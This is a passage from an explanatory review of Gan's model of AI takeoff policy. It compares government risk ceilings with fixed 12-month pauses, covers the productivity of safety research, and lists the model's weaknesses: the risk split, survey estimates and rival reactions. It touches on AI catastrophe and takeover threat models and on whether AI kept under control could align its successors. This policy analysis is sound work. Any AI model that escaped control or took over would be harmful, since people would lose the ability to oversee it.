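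Under this guarantee, customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, it could stop all other work for only 7.5 months and cut the five-year loss to 4 percent, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore greatly reduce what customers lose under the guarantee.

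If the government kept only the ceiling, it would have to accept whatever delay followed. In Gan's simulations, takeoff falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive as he assumes, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Because the ceiling limits only monthly risk, the total risk could reach 77 percent over 30 months, although it is far lower under the policies he simulates.

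A ceiling can also rule out an early pause. Suppose the ceiling is about three times looser, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, and half of early knowledge fades. A 12-month pause then stays within the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too little of what researchers learn still protects people at the end, and if it starts later, developers have already exceeded the ceiling.

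A fixed-length pause ends on schedule, but the remaining risk is uncertain. Gan tested 12-month pauses under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, starting each on its best date. Every pause lowered the chance of catastrophe, but most of the benefit depended on how the freed chips were used. When they went to safety research, the chance fell by 21 to 68 percentage points. When all the chips went to customers, as in the simplest stop that the AI Futures Project proposes, it fell by only 6 to 17 points.

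### Weaknesses of the model

The most important inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says his results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates. The equal split between state and step risk is his own assumption. If nearly all the danger came from steps, waiting would add almost no risk, but a pause in which people learned nothing would also do no good, and month 12.8 would be meaningless.

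Many people also put the overall risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent. When he reran the model at 25, 10 and 5 percent, the productivity limits stayed at 57 and 69 percent. But he tightened the ceiling in proportion each time, so the result shows only that a government aiming for the same relative reduction in risk faces the same difficulty. A government that kept the original ceiling would find both promises easier to keep.

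The model also assumes that danger stops at the end of takeoff, because AI that surpasses human experts and remains under control could help to align its successors. MIRI would reject this assumption because it thinks the worst danger begins at about that point.

Gan is the only author, and he discloses that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft under his direction. He checked the output and takes responsibility for it. The equation for a pause in which nothing is learned can be checked with a calculator, and it does give 4.7 points. The simulations of ceilings and lags are harder to check. An independent replication would be useful, particularly because Anthropic is one of the companies that these rules would bind.

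The model assumes that companies obey whatever rule the government sets and that compute grows at the same rate regardless, but a company that could use only a small share of its chips for research might buy more chips. The model also represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline, so the rival never reacts. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race directly in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They conclude that the danger depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology, because these affect how developers trade speed against safety. If the rival sped up when it saw the leader stop, the 12 months could shrink to six, and researchers would then have to be at least 72 percent as productive as Gan assumes, rather than 57 percent. A much longer pause could be possible if the rival slowed down too.
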